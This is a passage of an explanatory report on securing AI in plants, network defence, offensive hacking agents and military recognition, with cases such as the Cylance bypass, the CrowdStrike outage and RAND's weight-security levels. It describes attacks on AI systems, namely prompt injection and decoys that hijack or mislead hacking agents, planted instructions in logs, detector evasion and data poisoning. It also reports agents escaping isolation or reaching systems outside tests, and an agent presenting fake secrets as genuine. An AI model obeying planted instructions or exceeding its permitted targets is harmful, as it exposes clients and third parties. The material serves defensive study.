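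The case for letting AI make safety decisions is weakest for language models. CISA's guidance concludes that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because it can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough. Bye writes that an answer that is right 94% of the time may be good enough in some applications, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Other learned models can usually be made to give the same output for the same input, which makes them easier to test than language models.

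Language models can still be useful in the industry. Engineers at the US Argonne National Laboratory combined generative AI with the diagnostic tool PRO-AID to present the tool's findings more clearly to nuclear plant operators (Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*). *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents that run grid studies. Each step would leave an auditable record, access would depend on the user's role, and experts would validate critical results. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* also supports a role for agents in research, but argues that they should not set safety boundaries or make grid-operating decisions independently.

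Operators can get most of the benefits they want without letting a model act freely. A model can save hours of diagnosis by giving advice, and it can respond within seconds while staying inside fixed limits. Removing the limits mainly lets the model take large, unusual actions quickly, which is also what an attacker would want most. Even the autonomous robots and vehicles that Sheh and Stanley list among possible uses have redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers.

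### Testing in stages

CISA recommends testing AI first on equipment built for that purpose, where mistakes are harmless. For the generator, this can be a simulation in which engineers run thousands of faults, including forged readings and lost connections, and quickly fix what goes wrong. A simulation contains only the physics its designers included, so the model may learn to handle a generator simpler than the real one.

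The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, on realistic equipment that is not in production. Engineers connect a real controller to a computer that simulates the generator. The controller sends real commands and receives simulated readings, which can reveal delays and incompatible messages that a pure simulation would miss. Engineers also need to test the off switch and the return to conventional control at this stage, since both depend on the timing of real equipment.

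Testers who know the defences should then attack the system. Their knowledge should include the limits, the alarm thresholds and which sensors the safety system uses, because a patient intruder might learn the same things. Published language-model defences that looked almost perfect against fixed attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them. The operators should take part as well. Researchers at Ohio State University argue that companies must test people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance, because the model's accuracy alone doesn't show how its users will react when it is wrong.

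The model should enter production only after that, and with little authority at first. It might advise on one generator for a winter while the company compares its advice with what engineers find. Later, it might act within narrow limits when the grid has power to spare. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) also recommends introducing such tools gradually, so that operators can learn how far to trust them. It describes AI advice in the control rooms of transmission operators as still at an early stage and names GridOptions as one of the first such tools in use.

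Passing all these stages is limited evidence that a model is safe. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous errors is at most one in a million, a model would have to pass about three million independent tests with no dangerous errors. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and an attacker would try to create different ones. A failed attack by a hired team shows only that this team did not find a way in during the time it had.

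The result also applies only to the system the company tested. Retraining the model, replacing a sensor or letting a vendor add a remote connection can create a new weakness. Connecting an advisory model to the generator's breaker can too, even if the model stays the same. After any such change, the company should repeat the tests before it relies on the new arrangement.

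## What security does AI that defends networks need?

A model that looks for attackers is exposed to them every day, while a model in a plant may run for years without anyone trying to fool it. People who write malware want it to get past the malware detector, which examines files, usually before they run. An intruder wants to look like an ordinary employee to the intrusion detector, which examines network traffic and user behaviour. Many companies also let software respond to alarms automatically, for example by deleting a file, suspending an account or isolating a machine (cutting it off from the network). This gives attackers a second reason to study the detector, because they can do damage by causing a false alarm.

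### Why hardening may cost ordinary detection

The break-even formula can show whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy, if a company can estimate how often attackers will try to fool the model. Wyatt Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the choice is harder when the model has to predict the attacker's behaviour.

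Some attackers will get past a detector that looks for traffic between malware and the server that controls it, however the developer trains it. Training it on disguised traffic can help it recognize such traffic, but it may then miss more traffic that isn't disguised.

Say a company faces 1,000 attacks a year. An ordinary detector misses 1% of undisguised attacks and all disguised ones, while a hardened detector misses 4% of both. The hardened detector therefore misses 40 attacks however many are disguised. The ordinary one misses about 30 if 20 are disguised, and about 60 if 50 are. The hardened detector misses fewer attacks once more than about 3% are disguised. But attackers control that share and can raise it as soon as they notice that disguises work.

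Hoffman gives several reasons why the balance is hard to keep. Attackers can probe a detector indefinitely, and with enough attempts they will probably get past even a very accurate one. They also learn from one another, since an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. They supply part of the training data, so an intruder might teach a detector to treat their presence as normal. And because malware and networks keep changing, the developer has to keep retraining the model while attackers do all this.

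Hoffman also presents a good counterargument. An attacker has to succeed at a series of steps, and disguised malware must still work. A company can run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can safely watch what it does. Vendors that combine models with such tools generally don't see attacks on the models as a significant threat. But Hoffman worries about what will happen as companies rely more on the models. A vendor whose customers mostly face opportunistic criminals may tune its model against those criminals and leave a utility that uses the same product exposed to a hostile state.

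### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past an antivirus product from Cylance, which BlackBerry owned. The product used a neural network to classify programs, and the network had learned to treat text from a popular video game as strong evidence that a program was harmless. The researchers added such text to malware without changing what the malware did. SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's decision to whitelist the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms.

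According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the top ten malware of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance's own tests found a 50% success rate. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, says an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

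BlackBerry (2019) added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features from a file, trained the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company also disputed the researchers' claim of a "universal" bypass, because the trick defeated only one component of the product.

Cylance began installing the fix automatically on 21 July, three days after the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the known text and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade the model. Skylight Cyber updated *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) on 7 September to say that the home edition was still vulnerable and that Skylight had been unable to verify the fix in the business edition. Both CERT and Skylight recommended keeping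 older methods, such as signatures of known malware, alongside the model.

### Does the trade-off persist in current detectors?

Recent experiments suggest that some protection has almost no downside, but complete protection still has serious drawbacks. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) ran eight automated attacks on detectors of Windows malware. Among common types of model, random forests resisted all eight attacks on 81% of malware samples, and gradient-boosted trees did so on 75%. After training on examples of attacks, both resisted all eight on about 95% of samples, and their ordinary detection did not get worse.

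To stop every attack tested, Gimenez and colleagues had to discard all the features that the example attacks could reduce. This lowered the score for ordinary detection, which is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one, from 96.2% to 95.2% for the random forest and from 97.5% to 93.8% for the trees. A mathematical guarantee that adding harmless material can never lower a file's score requires a monotonic model, which counts only signs of malice. Such a model would rule out the Cylance trick, but it reduced detection much more. With 40 features that attackers find hard to reduce, monotonic trees scored 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees.

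This protection may also be narrower than it looks, because the training examples and the test attacks seem to come from the same toolkit. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Their hardening reduced the success rate of a realistic attack on Windows malware detection from 13% to 5.1%, while ordinary detection stayed about the same. A heavier version gave only slightly more protection and reduced malware detection by 32% to 44%. Neither version helped against a different, white-box attack that altered the model's numerical inputs directly.

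The largest of these studies, *REPLICANT* (2026) by McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, hardened seven detectors of Android malware. Attackers with full knowledge of the original detectors almost always got past them. Against the hardened ones, two attack methods succeeded 9.9% and 16.3% of the time. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score for ordinary detection in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8, though one detector lost almost 18 points and another gained slightly.

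McFadden and colleagues then hardened the detectors against only half of the modifications an attacker could make to a program. Attacks limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attacks that could use all the modifications succeeded 91.3% of the time. Retraining the hardened detectors every month on ordinary new malware made them much more accurate over three years, but raised the success rate of an old attack from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding disguised samples to each update kept nearly all of the accuracy and held the attack's success rate to 0.6%. That attack did not adapt during the three years, so a real attacker would probably succeed more often.

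Intrusion detectors show a similar pattern, although the evidence is weaker. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that the most accurate model, at 99.98%, lost 73 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers slightly altered its inputs, while another model still scored 95.48%. A buyer who compared only ordinary accuracy would have chosen the less robust model. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports better robustness with similar performance on ordinary inputs, but leaves tests against new adaptive attacks to future work. According to *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), few studies yet compare attacks, models and defences under the same conditions.

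Hoffman's trade-off therefore persists, but it is milder than a strict choice between two kinds of attacker. A vendor can protect a model well against known tricks with little or no loss of accuracy. The vendor has to maintain that protection, because it can fail when attackers learn a new trick or when the vendor retrains the model carelessly.

### Ten attacks among ten million events

False alarms outnumber real ones even more heavily on a network than with the generator model, because attacks are so rare among everyday events. Suppose a company's network produces 10 million events a day, such as logins and connections, and 10 of them are malicious. The detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it raises an alarm for one harmless event in a thousand. Each day it produces

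10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Raising the recall to 100% would barely help, because it would add one true alarm every ten days. The false positive rate matters far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% |
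| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% |

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking 10,000 alarms a day takes more than 800 hours, or the working day of about 100 people. A company could replace these analysts with software that acts on every alarm. If it has 5,000 machines and each alarm isolates one for half an hour, the average machine would lose its connection twice a day, and about 200 machines would be offline at any moment, nearly all of them because of false alarms.

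A second detector can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same error rates as the first, the two would both flag the same 10 or so harmless events a day and 9.8 of the 10 malicious ones, so about half of the events flagged by both would be malicious.

Vendors work at a far larger scale. Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021) reports that the security company CrowdStrike collected around 250 billion events a day from its customers. At that volume, a false positive rate of one in a million would still mean 250,000 false alarms a day. Vendors are therefore under intense pressure to suppress false alarms, and if SC Media's account is right, that pressure helped create the blind spot in Cylance's product.

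### How an attacker can use the defender

An attacker who can't break into a machine may be able to make the defender disconnect it. Suppose a water company uses a server to pass operators' commands to its pumping stations, and the company's response software isolates any machine that seems infected. An intruder on an office laptop could send the server files or traffic that look like an infection. The software would then cut off the server, and the operators would lose control of the stations. The intruder wouldn't need a password for the server, because the software already has permission to isolate it.

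Making a harmless decoy look malicious is probably easier than making malware look harmless. Disguised malware still has to work, whereas a decoy only has to show well-known signs of an infection, which anyone can copy.

Decoys can also hide a real attack. If 200 alarms arrive each day and staff can check only 100, chosen at random, a real alarm has a 50% chance of being checked. If the attacker adds 1,800 decoys, the chance falls to 5%. Checking the most serious alarms first helps only until the attacker makes the decoys look serious. If a language model sorts the alarms, the attacker can also mislead it by planting instructions in the logs.

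Hoffman predicts that attackers will provoke false alarms to destroy trust in a defence, for example by getting a detector to label legitimate files as malware. This forecast is plausible because staff who have restored the pumping server three times in a week may well switch off automatic response altogether, which could be what the attacker wanted.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The outage was not a cyberattack, according to CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners*, but it shows how much harm a trusted defensive tool can do in a short time.

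CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can watch and block other programs but an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new detection rule used 21 pieces of information about an event, while Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon looked for the missing item in memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. Tests had not revealed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st item. The program that checked new rules was wrongly designed to expect all 21 items. CrowdStrike released the rule without trying it on a small group of customers first, partly because its earlier rules of this type had worked.

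Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget. It still halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. Delta Air Lines, which was seeking damages, put its loss at more than $500 million (Fortune, 2024). Ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again.

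The faulty file contained rules written by people. CrowdStrike describes these rules as separate from its AI models, so the outage is not evidence of how reliable those models are. But a learned detector with permission to delete files on millions of machines could cause disruption on a similar scale. If a bad update or poisoned data made it classify a common business program as malware, it could remove the program from all those machines within minutes.

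### Requirements

A company should use detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as a file's contents, its behaviour in a sandbox and the traffic it produces. Hoffman warns that differently trained models may still learn the same misleading pattern if they examine the same data. One of the detectors can be monotonic, because its weak overall accuracy matters less when it is used alongside others. Microsoft's antivirus service already used three monotonic models in 2021. An alarm from any one detector can justify a review by an analyst, but automatic action should require at least two to agree.

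Limits on automatic action should depend on the machine, because wrongly isolating a laptop costs an hour of someone's work and wrongly isolating a control server can stop the water. A utility might set them like this:

| Asset | What the software may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | Isolate it for an hour | Wiping it |
| Employee's account | End current sessions and ask for a new login | Closing the account |
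| Shared office server | Block a single suspicious connection | Isolating the server |
| Server that controls plant equipment | Raise an alarm | Any action, agreed with the plant's operators |

The software should also have a limit on how many computers it can isolate in total. If it has isolated 20 laptops in an hour, it should stop and call someone, because either the attack is too big for it to handle or the detector is wrong.

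If the software is allowed to act, it should start with actions that staff can undo, which limits the damage from ordinary mistakes as well as from decoys. It can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, and end a machine's isolation automatically unless an analyst extends it. Staff also need a way to reach an isolated machine that does not depend on the connection the software has cut.

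Updates should go to a small group of machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to 1% of the affected devices and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when and where to install such updates. It says the stages should also reveal a sudden rise in false alarms. But staging makes most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, and it would not reveal a backdoor.

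Training data needs protection because attackers contribute to it by attacking. Security companies also share malware samples through sites such as VirusTotal, and Hoffman cites a reported case in which someone uploaded altered ransomware there, possibly to poison the data. Some products combine what models on many customers' networks have learned, so an intruder on one network could affect all the others. A vendor should therefore limit how much any one source can change the model, and also test each new version on a fixed set of files, as with a spam filter.

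Finally, the testers should adapt their attacks to the product. Hoffman reports that the Chinese military buys foreign antivirus products, probably to find ways past them, so a vendor should assume that capable attackers can practise on a copy. Testers need to try modifications that the vendor did not use in training, since the Android detectors failed badly against those. They should also try to make the response software isolate something important, because a test of recall alone would not reveal that weakness. The vendor should repeat the tests after retraining, as with AI used in a plant.

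### Is human approval too slow?

An automated attacker can use the time that approval takes. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Hoffman quotes, said that defending without AI against attackers working at machine speed is "an invitation to disaster". The intrusion in Monterrey supports the concern, since Claude did days or weeks of work there in hours. If an intruder reaches a new machine every ten minutes and an analyst takes an hour to approve isolating a machine, the intruder reaches six more in that hour.

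Whether that justifies automatic action depends on how often the alarms are right. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, B the harm that acting at once prevents compared with waiting for approval, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Automatic action is worthwhile if

qB > (1 − q)C, or B/C > (1 − q)/q

With the single detector, q is about 0.001, so automatic isolation is justified only if the harm it prevents is more than about 1,000 times the cost of a mistake. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $50, the delay it avoids would have to cost more than about $50,000. With two independent detectors, q is about 0.5, and the delay only has to cost more than about $50. An intruder who gains six more machines will almost certainly do more harm than that, so automatic isolation makes sense for laptops with two such detectors.

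The case for automatic isolation is much weaker for the server that controls the pumps. If isolating it by mistake costs $100,000, even two good detectors justify automatic action only when the delay would cost about that much. Attackers also have the most reason to send decoys to this server, and every decoy lowers q. The company can instead reduce B by keeping someone on call who can decide within five minutes, and by letting the software immediately isolate the office laptops an intruder would use to try to reach the server.

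## What security does AI used for attack need?

AI used for attack includes hacking agents and models that pick out targets for weapons. Criminals use it to steal money and data. Testers use it to break into a company's systems with the company's permission and report how they did it. States use it for espionage, sabotage and war. All of them may use the same software. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent for testers that appeared in July 2026. By late August criminals and spies were using it in real intrusions, sometimes gaining privileged access within hours.

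Hoffman warns that defenders may have to trade accuracy for robustness, but thinks attackers have less to worry about because their tools often need to work only once. If a criminal uses an agent to attack 10,000 companies and it breaks into 0.1% of them, the criminal has ten victims. The 9,990 failures waste little more than computing time, so making the agent harder to fool may not be worth the expense.

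### Why one success is not enough for a lawful user

A state that wants to disable one particular plant can't make up for a failure by attacking thousands of others. If the operation takes ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A failed attempt can also expose the operation. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, describe two cases involving conventional malware. In 2014 a victim reportedly discovered Havex, a program that gathered information about industrial networks, after the program accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. In 2017 attackers reached the safety system of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but an error in their code made the system shut the plant down. Without the error they could have caused physical damage. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly avoided such mistakes by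 first testing it on many uranium enrichment machines, which was expensive.

Lawful users are also accountable for what the tool does to third parties. A security tester has permission to attack only the systems named in a contract, and breaking into another company's server may be a crime even if the AI agent targeted it by mistake. A state that attacks a military target may also damage a hospital on the same network.

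The tool itself can leak and be used by others, as happened in 2017 with a tool that did not require AI. In April, someone leaked EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. The WannaCry malware used it the next month to spread to British hospitals and many other organisations. In June, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blame on the Russian military, also used it and spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

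States also risk escalation. An agent that maps a rival's network to gather intelligence can look just like one preparing an attack. Hoffman argues that machine learning may give states more reason to enter each other's networks early, because they will want to study the other side's models before a conflict. In a crisis, the victim may assume an attack is imminent. Hoffman therefore calls on the United States and its allies to be cautious in offensive operations and to explain their intentions to adversaries.

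### How a target can hijack a hacking agent

A hacking agent has to read text that its target controls, such as web pages, file names and error messages, so it is open to prompt injection.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defence that exploits this weakness. Mantis adds decoy services to a computer, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. Ordinary users have no reason to exploit a decoy, so Mantis treats any agent that does so as hostile and puts instructions in the decoy's reply, hidden from anyone looking at the screen. These instructions can let Mantis take control of the computer running the agent, or send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes the attacker's time and money.

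Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three hacking agents on three practice machines with easy flaws, running each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke in in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and it misled them as intended about 95% of the time. The easy machines made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could quickly find the real flaw and ignore the decoy. But the agents used models from 2024, and nobody had prepared them for such a trap.

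The same trick works against lawful testers. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set up a malicious server and had CAI, a popular testing agent, examine it. The server hijacked the agent in 128 of 140 attempts, on average within about 20 seconds. In one case the agent's software marked the server's reply as data, but the model seemed to take this as a sign that the text was trustworthy.

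A tester's computer may hold passwords and lists of unfixed weaknesses for several clients, so one hostile server could expose all of them. In one demonstration, a hostile server obtained the tester's access key for an AI service.

After Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning added filters and other checks, none of the 140 attacks worked. But CAI's developers were involved in the test, and they repeated known attacks against defences built to stop them. An attacker who adapted to the new defences might still get through.

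### Decoys that contain no instructions

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that AI developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Developers will find it harder to protect an agent from false evidence, because an agent has to rely on some of what it finds to do its job.

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) used fake passwords, misleading clues and loops to exploit the biases and limited memory of language models. They reported protecting all eleven of their practice machines, mostly without prompt injection.

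Roh and colleagues combined decoys with a copy of the real application. Their defence works like this:

1. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's code and plans fake pages and fake passwords that would interest an intruder.
2. An ordinary program, the router, monitors each visitor. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if they use a fake password, open a fake page or send a known type of attack to a part of the application that the plan marks as risky.
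3. From then on, the router sends all of that visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application with a fake secret in it.

If the attacker later finds a real flaw, the exploit works only on the copy. Planning cost about $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The table compares the results with those of Mantis:

| Experiment | Attacker | Real break-ins without the defence | With the defence |
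|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Three agents with 2024 models | 134 of 150 | Under 3% |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| Roh and colleagues, new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ARTEX's exploit worked in about half of its runs against the decoys, so it could still break in, but it was attacking a copy instead of the real system. The defence could fail if an attacker succeeded before the router confirmed they were an attacker. An attacker who changed identity would also start again as a new visitor, which the experiment did not test.

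Errors in the agent's reports may matter more to a lawful user than the break-ins it missed. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly identified one decoy but presented another as real. A tester who passed on such a report would have the client's engineers work on a problem that does not exist, perhaps while a real one went unreported. A spy agency could base a decision on invented documents.

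Decoys do not always fool an agent. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) found that a small model ignored every decoy when a real password was available elsewhere. Ghifiardi also ran 60 sessions with another small model, which stole the protected records in all 20 sessions where the password was exposed and in none of the 20 where it had been removed. Replacing the password with a fake one also reduced the thefts to zero. The decoy therefore prevented no more thefts than removing the password did, but it identified the attacker in 19 of those 20 sessions. In a separate trial, a legitimate agent also used the fake password, although it already had the correct one, and the system blocked it.

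An attacker can also prepare an agent to recognize decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave one version of a hacking agent a description of the signs that reveal common decoys. That version identified 97% of the decoys, compared with 19% for an otherwise identical version without the description. For decoys that imitate industrial equipment, the share rose from 11% to 97%. Both versions had seen nearly the same evidence, but the prepared one was far better at interpreting it. The prepared version mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

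Cordeiro and colleagues also found ways to attack the decoys. They froze one that imitates industrial controllers, leaving no record in its log, and changed the information that another reported.

These were well-known open-source decoys, and the signs that give them away have been published. The decoys of Roh and colleagues were new for each application, so a list of known signs might help much less in spotting them. Their attackers had also been warned to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX still fell for the decoys. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), by the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human testers. It also concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people.

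A lawful user should therefore give an agent the known signs of decoys, which takes almost no effort, but should still expect some false evidence to mislead it.

### What if a rival steals the model?

A stolen exploit loses most of its value once its victims install a fix, but a stolen model can keep looking for new weaknesses, and its owner cannot recall it. The thief can also train it to stop refusing requests, or study it to learn which decoys and hidden instructions fool it. The model's weights (its parameters) therefore need protection even when few people are allowed to use the model.

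Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, defined five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker whom a developer should be able to keep from stealing the weights:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
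| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The report's level 2 attacker is one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000, while its level 5 attacker is a group of about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. Grading security by attacker makes sense because a measure that stops a burglar, such as a locked server room, may do little against an agency that can bribe an employee or tamper with a computer before delivery.

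Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping copies of the weights in a few closely guarded places, allowing very few people access, and limiting how much data can leave through the remaining connections. Limits on outgoing data help because the files are large. At 100 megabytes a second, an intruder could copy one terabyte, a plausible size for a large model, in under three hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take more than eleven days, which gives the owner more time to notice.

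In May 2025 Anthropic introduced limits of this kind and required two people to authorise access to weights. It aimed these measures mainly at capable non-state attackers, so they fall well short of level 5. According to the RAND report, level 5 was out of reach in 2024, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The SL5 Task Force has since begun working on designs for it.

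A criminal may not need to steal anything, because ARTEX is free. Level 5 protection makes sense only for a model that can do much more than public models, and the extra security loses its value when a public model catches up.

Restricting access matters too, since someone with an account can misuse a model without its weights. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. A small group is easier to vet and monitor, but each member's account becomes more attractive to thieves. The restriction also delays help for defenders outside the group, such as a small water utility looking for its own weaknesses.

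### Disguising objects from military recognition

An enemy can fool a military recognition model without tampering with its software, by changing how the objects in front of its sensors look. This is called evasion. It resembles ordinary camouflage, except that the disguise has to fool a computer and may be obvious to a person.

The best-known wartime case is Russia's use of car tyres. From 2023, satellite photographs showed tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. Some observers thought they were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation at a public event in September 2024. According to The War Zone, Moore said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

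Moore's statement is good evidence that the method can work against some models, but it doesn't show that the tyres ever saved an aircraft. The public doesn't know which models Moore meant. Some missiles compare the view ahead with a stored picture of the target, and they can do this without a learned model. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers at several Russian bases, and videos showed tyres on some of them. We can learn little about recognition from that attack either, because people guided the drones for at least part of the flight.

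Developers can train a recognition model on pictures of disguised aircraft, but the enemy can then change the disguise. Combining different kinds of sensor helps more. Tyres placed on an aircraft may change its outline in a photograph, but they won't necessarily hide its heat or its radar reflection.

A recognition system that only suggests where an analyst should look can make many more errors than one that aims a weapon. If a system that aims a weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it can kill civilians, which is worse than missing a chance to destroy a bomber. An enemy might even cause such a mistake by making a civilian vehicle look like a weapon.

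### Controls for lawful users

**Target limits.** Software outside the model should enforce the list of permitted targets, because a misled agent may ignore a list in its instructions. In Ghifiardi's experiments, the agent's web tool could reach only one address, so no planted text could send it elsewhere. Such limits are needed because in 2026 developers' own agents reached real systems outside their tests. The list must be kept up to date, because an internet address that belongs to the client today may belong to a stranger next month. States may not know every machine on a target's network in advance, so they need a way to confirm a machine's identity before the agent acts on it.

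**Isolation.** The agent should run on a computer whose loss would do little harm. It should hold material for only one client and have no connection to the tester's other systems, and the tester should erase it after each job. Roh and colleagues ran ARTEX on closed networks whose only outside connection was to its language model, and they checked the barriers before each set of runs. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that an attacker who finds a flaw in the isolation software might still escape. Criminals can also isolate their agents, which Pasquini and colleagues admit would limit Mantis's counterattack.

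A person should approve any action by an AI agent that could destroy data, affect physical equipment, extend the operation to another organisation's network or harm someone. This is partly because a commander or test manager has to answer for the result, and partly because the agent can't judge how a foreign government will interpret an intrusion.

A person who approves an agent's actions needs evidence besides the agent's report, because a decoy that fooled the agent may fool the person as well. A tester can ask the client whether a password is genuine before relying on it. A spy agency needs a second source, such as an intercepted message or a different sensor, because it can't ask its target.

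**Protected weights.** The owner should choose a security level based on who would want the model and what they could do with it. A testing company that uses a public model has no secret weights, but it must still protect its access keys and its clients' reports. A state with a model far better than any public one should expect its strongest rivals to try to steal it, so it needs level 5. If the state can't reach that level, it should expect the model to be used against it one day. It can prepare by repairing the weaknesses the model finds in its own country's systems, although the repairs may reveal those weaknesses to others who use the same products.

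A penetration tester needs a complete record of an AI agent's actions to separate real findings from planted ones and to undo changes on the client's systems. A state needs the same kind of record to investigate a mistake or show an ally what happened. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a system that checks each recorded action against legal rules and gives the agent corrections before its next step.

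Ghifiardi's logs can reveal tampering because each entry includes a fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Ghifiardi acknowledges that someone who can replace the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint. A copy should therefore go to a computer that neither the agent nor its operator can alter.

An AI agent used for attack needs a reliable stop. Its owner should be able to cut its connection and cancel its passwords without its cooperation. Fixed limits on time and the number of actions are useful even when nobody is watching. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, such limits stopped all five attacking agents before the defence had blocked any of them. The limits also stopped the legitimate agent before it could finish its work, so the owner has to set them carefully.

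Stopping the agent does not remove programs it has already left on other computers, so these need an expiry date after which they delete themselves. Code that copies itself between computers is even harder to stop, because no one may know where all the copies are. Hoffman lists malware with more autonomy among the risky tools that states might release to get past AI defences. A lawful user should not let an agent release code that can spread without limit.

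### What secrecy hides

Criminals will ignore most of these controls, so AI companies have to restrict what criminals can get. Testers' clients can demand the controls in a contract and inspect the records. States face much less outside pressure, and military AI is exempt from some laws that cover civilian uses.

Because state programmes are secret, outsiders can't check how often an agent has attacked the wrong system, whether a person really approved each strike, or how well a government protects its models. They also can't compare failures with successes, since a successful operation may never become known. The public knows about Havex and the Saudi plant because those operations went wrong, so the known cases show which mistakes can happen but not how often they do.

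A government could still ask inspectors who have security clearance but work outside the programme to test its controls. The inspectors could plant decoys in a practice network, try to direct the agent at targets it is not permitted to attack, and use the stop control in the middle of an attack. The government could publish the number of tests and failures without revealing how the agent works.

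## How do laws and standards tie security requirements to stakes?

Companies that build or use AI increasingly have to follow published rules, most of which require different levels of security for different systems. Some grade a system by the harm its failure could cause, others by the attacker it should withstand, and the European Union's AI Act grades it mainly by its purpose.

### Grading by harm and grading by attacker

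US federal agencies base a system's security requirements on the harm that a security failure could cause. Under FIPS 199, a NIST standard from 2004, an agency separately rates the potential effect of losing the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low if the effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic, for example if people could die. Under a companion standard, the agency gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings and starts from the set of security controls for that rating.

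FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant's control system, which holds live sensor readings and routine office data. Leaked readings would do little harm, but false or missing ones could be catastrophic. The initial ratings are therefore low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because a breach could also reveal information about the system itself, and the system as a whole is rated high.

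IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, grades by attacker. Engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and choose a target level for each zone:

| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
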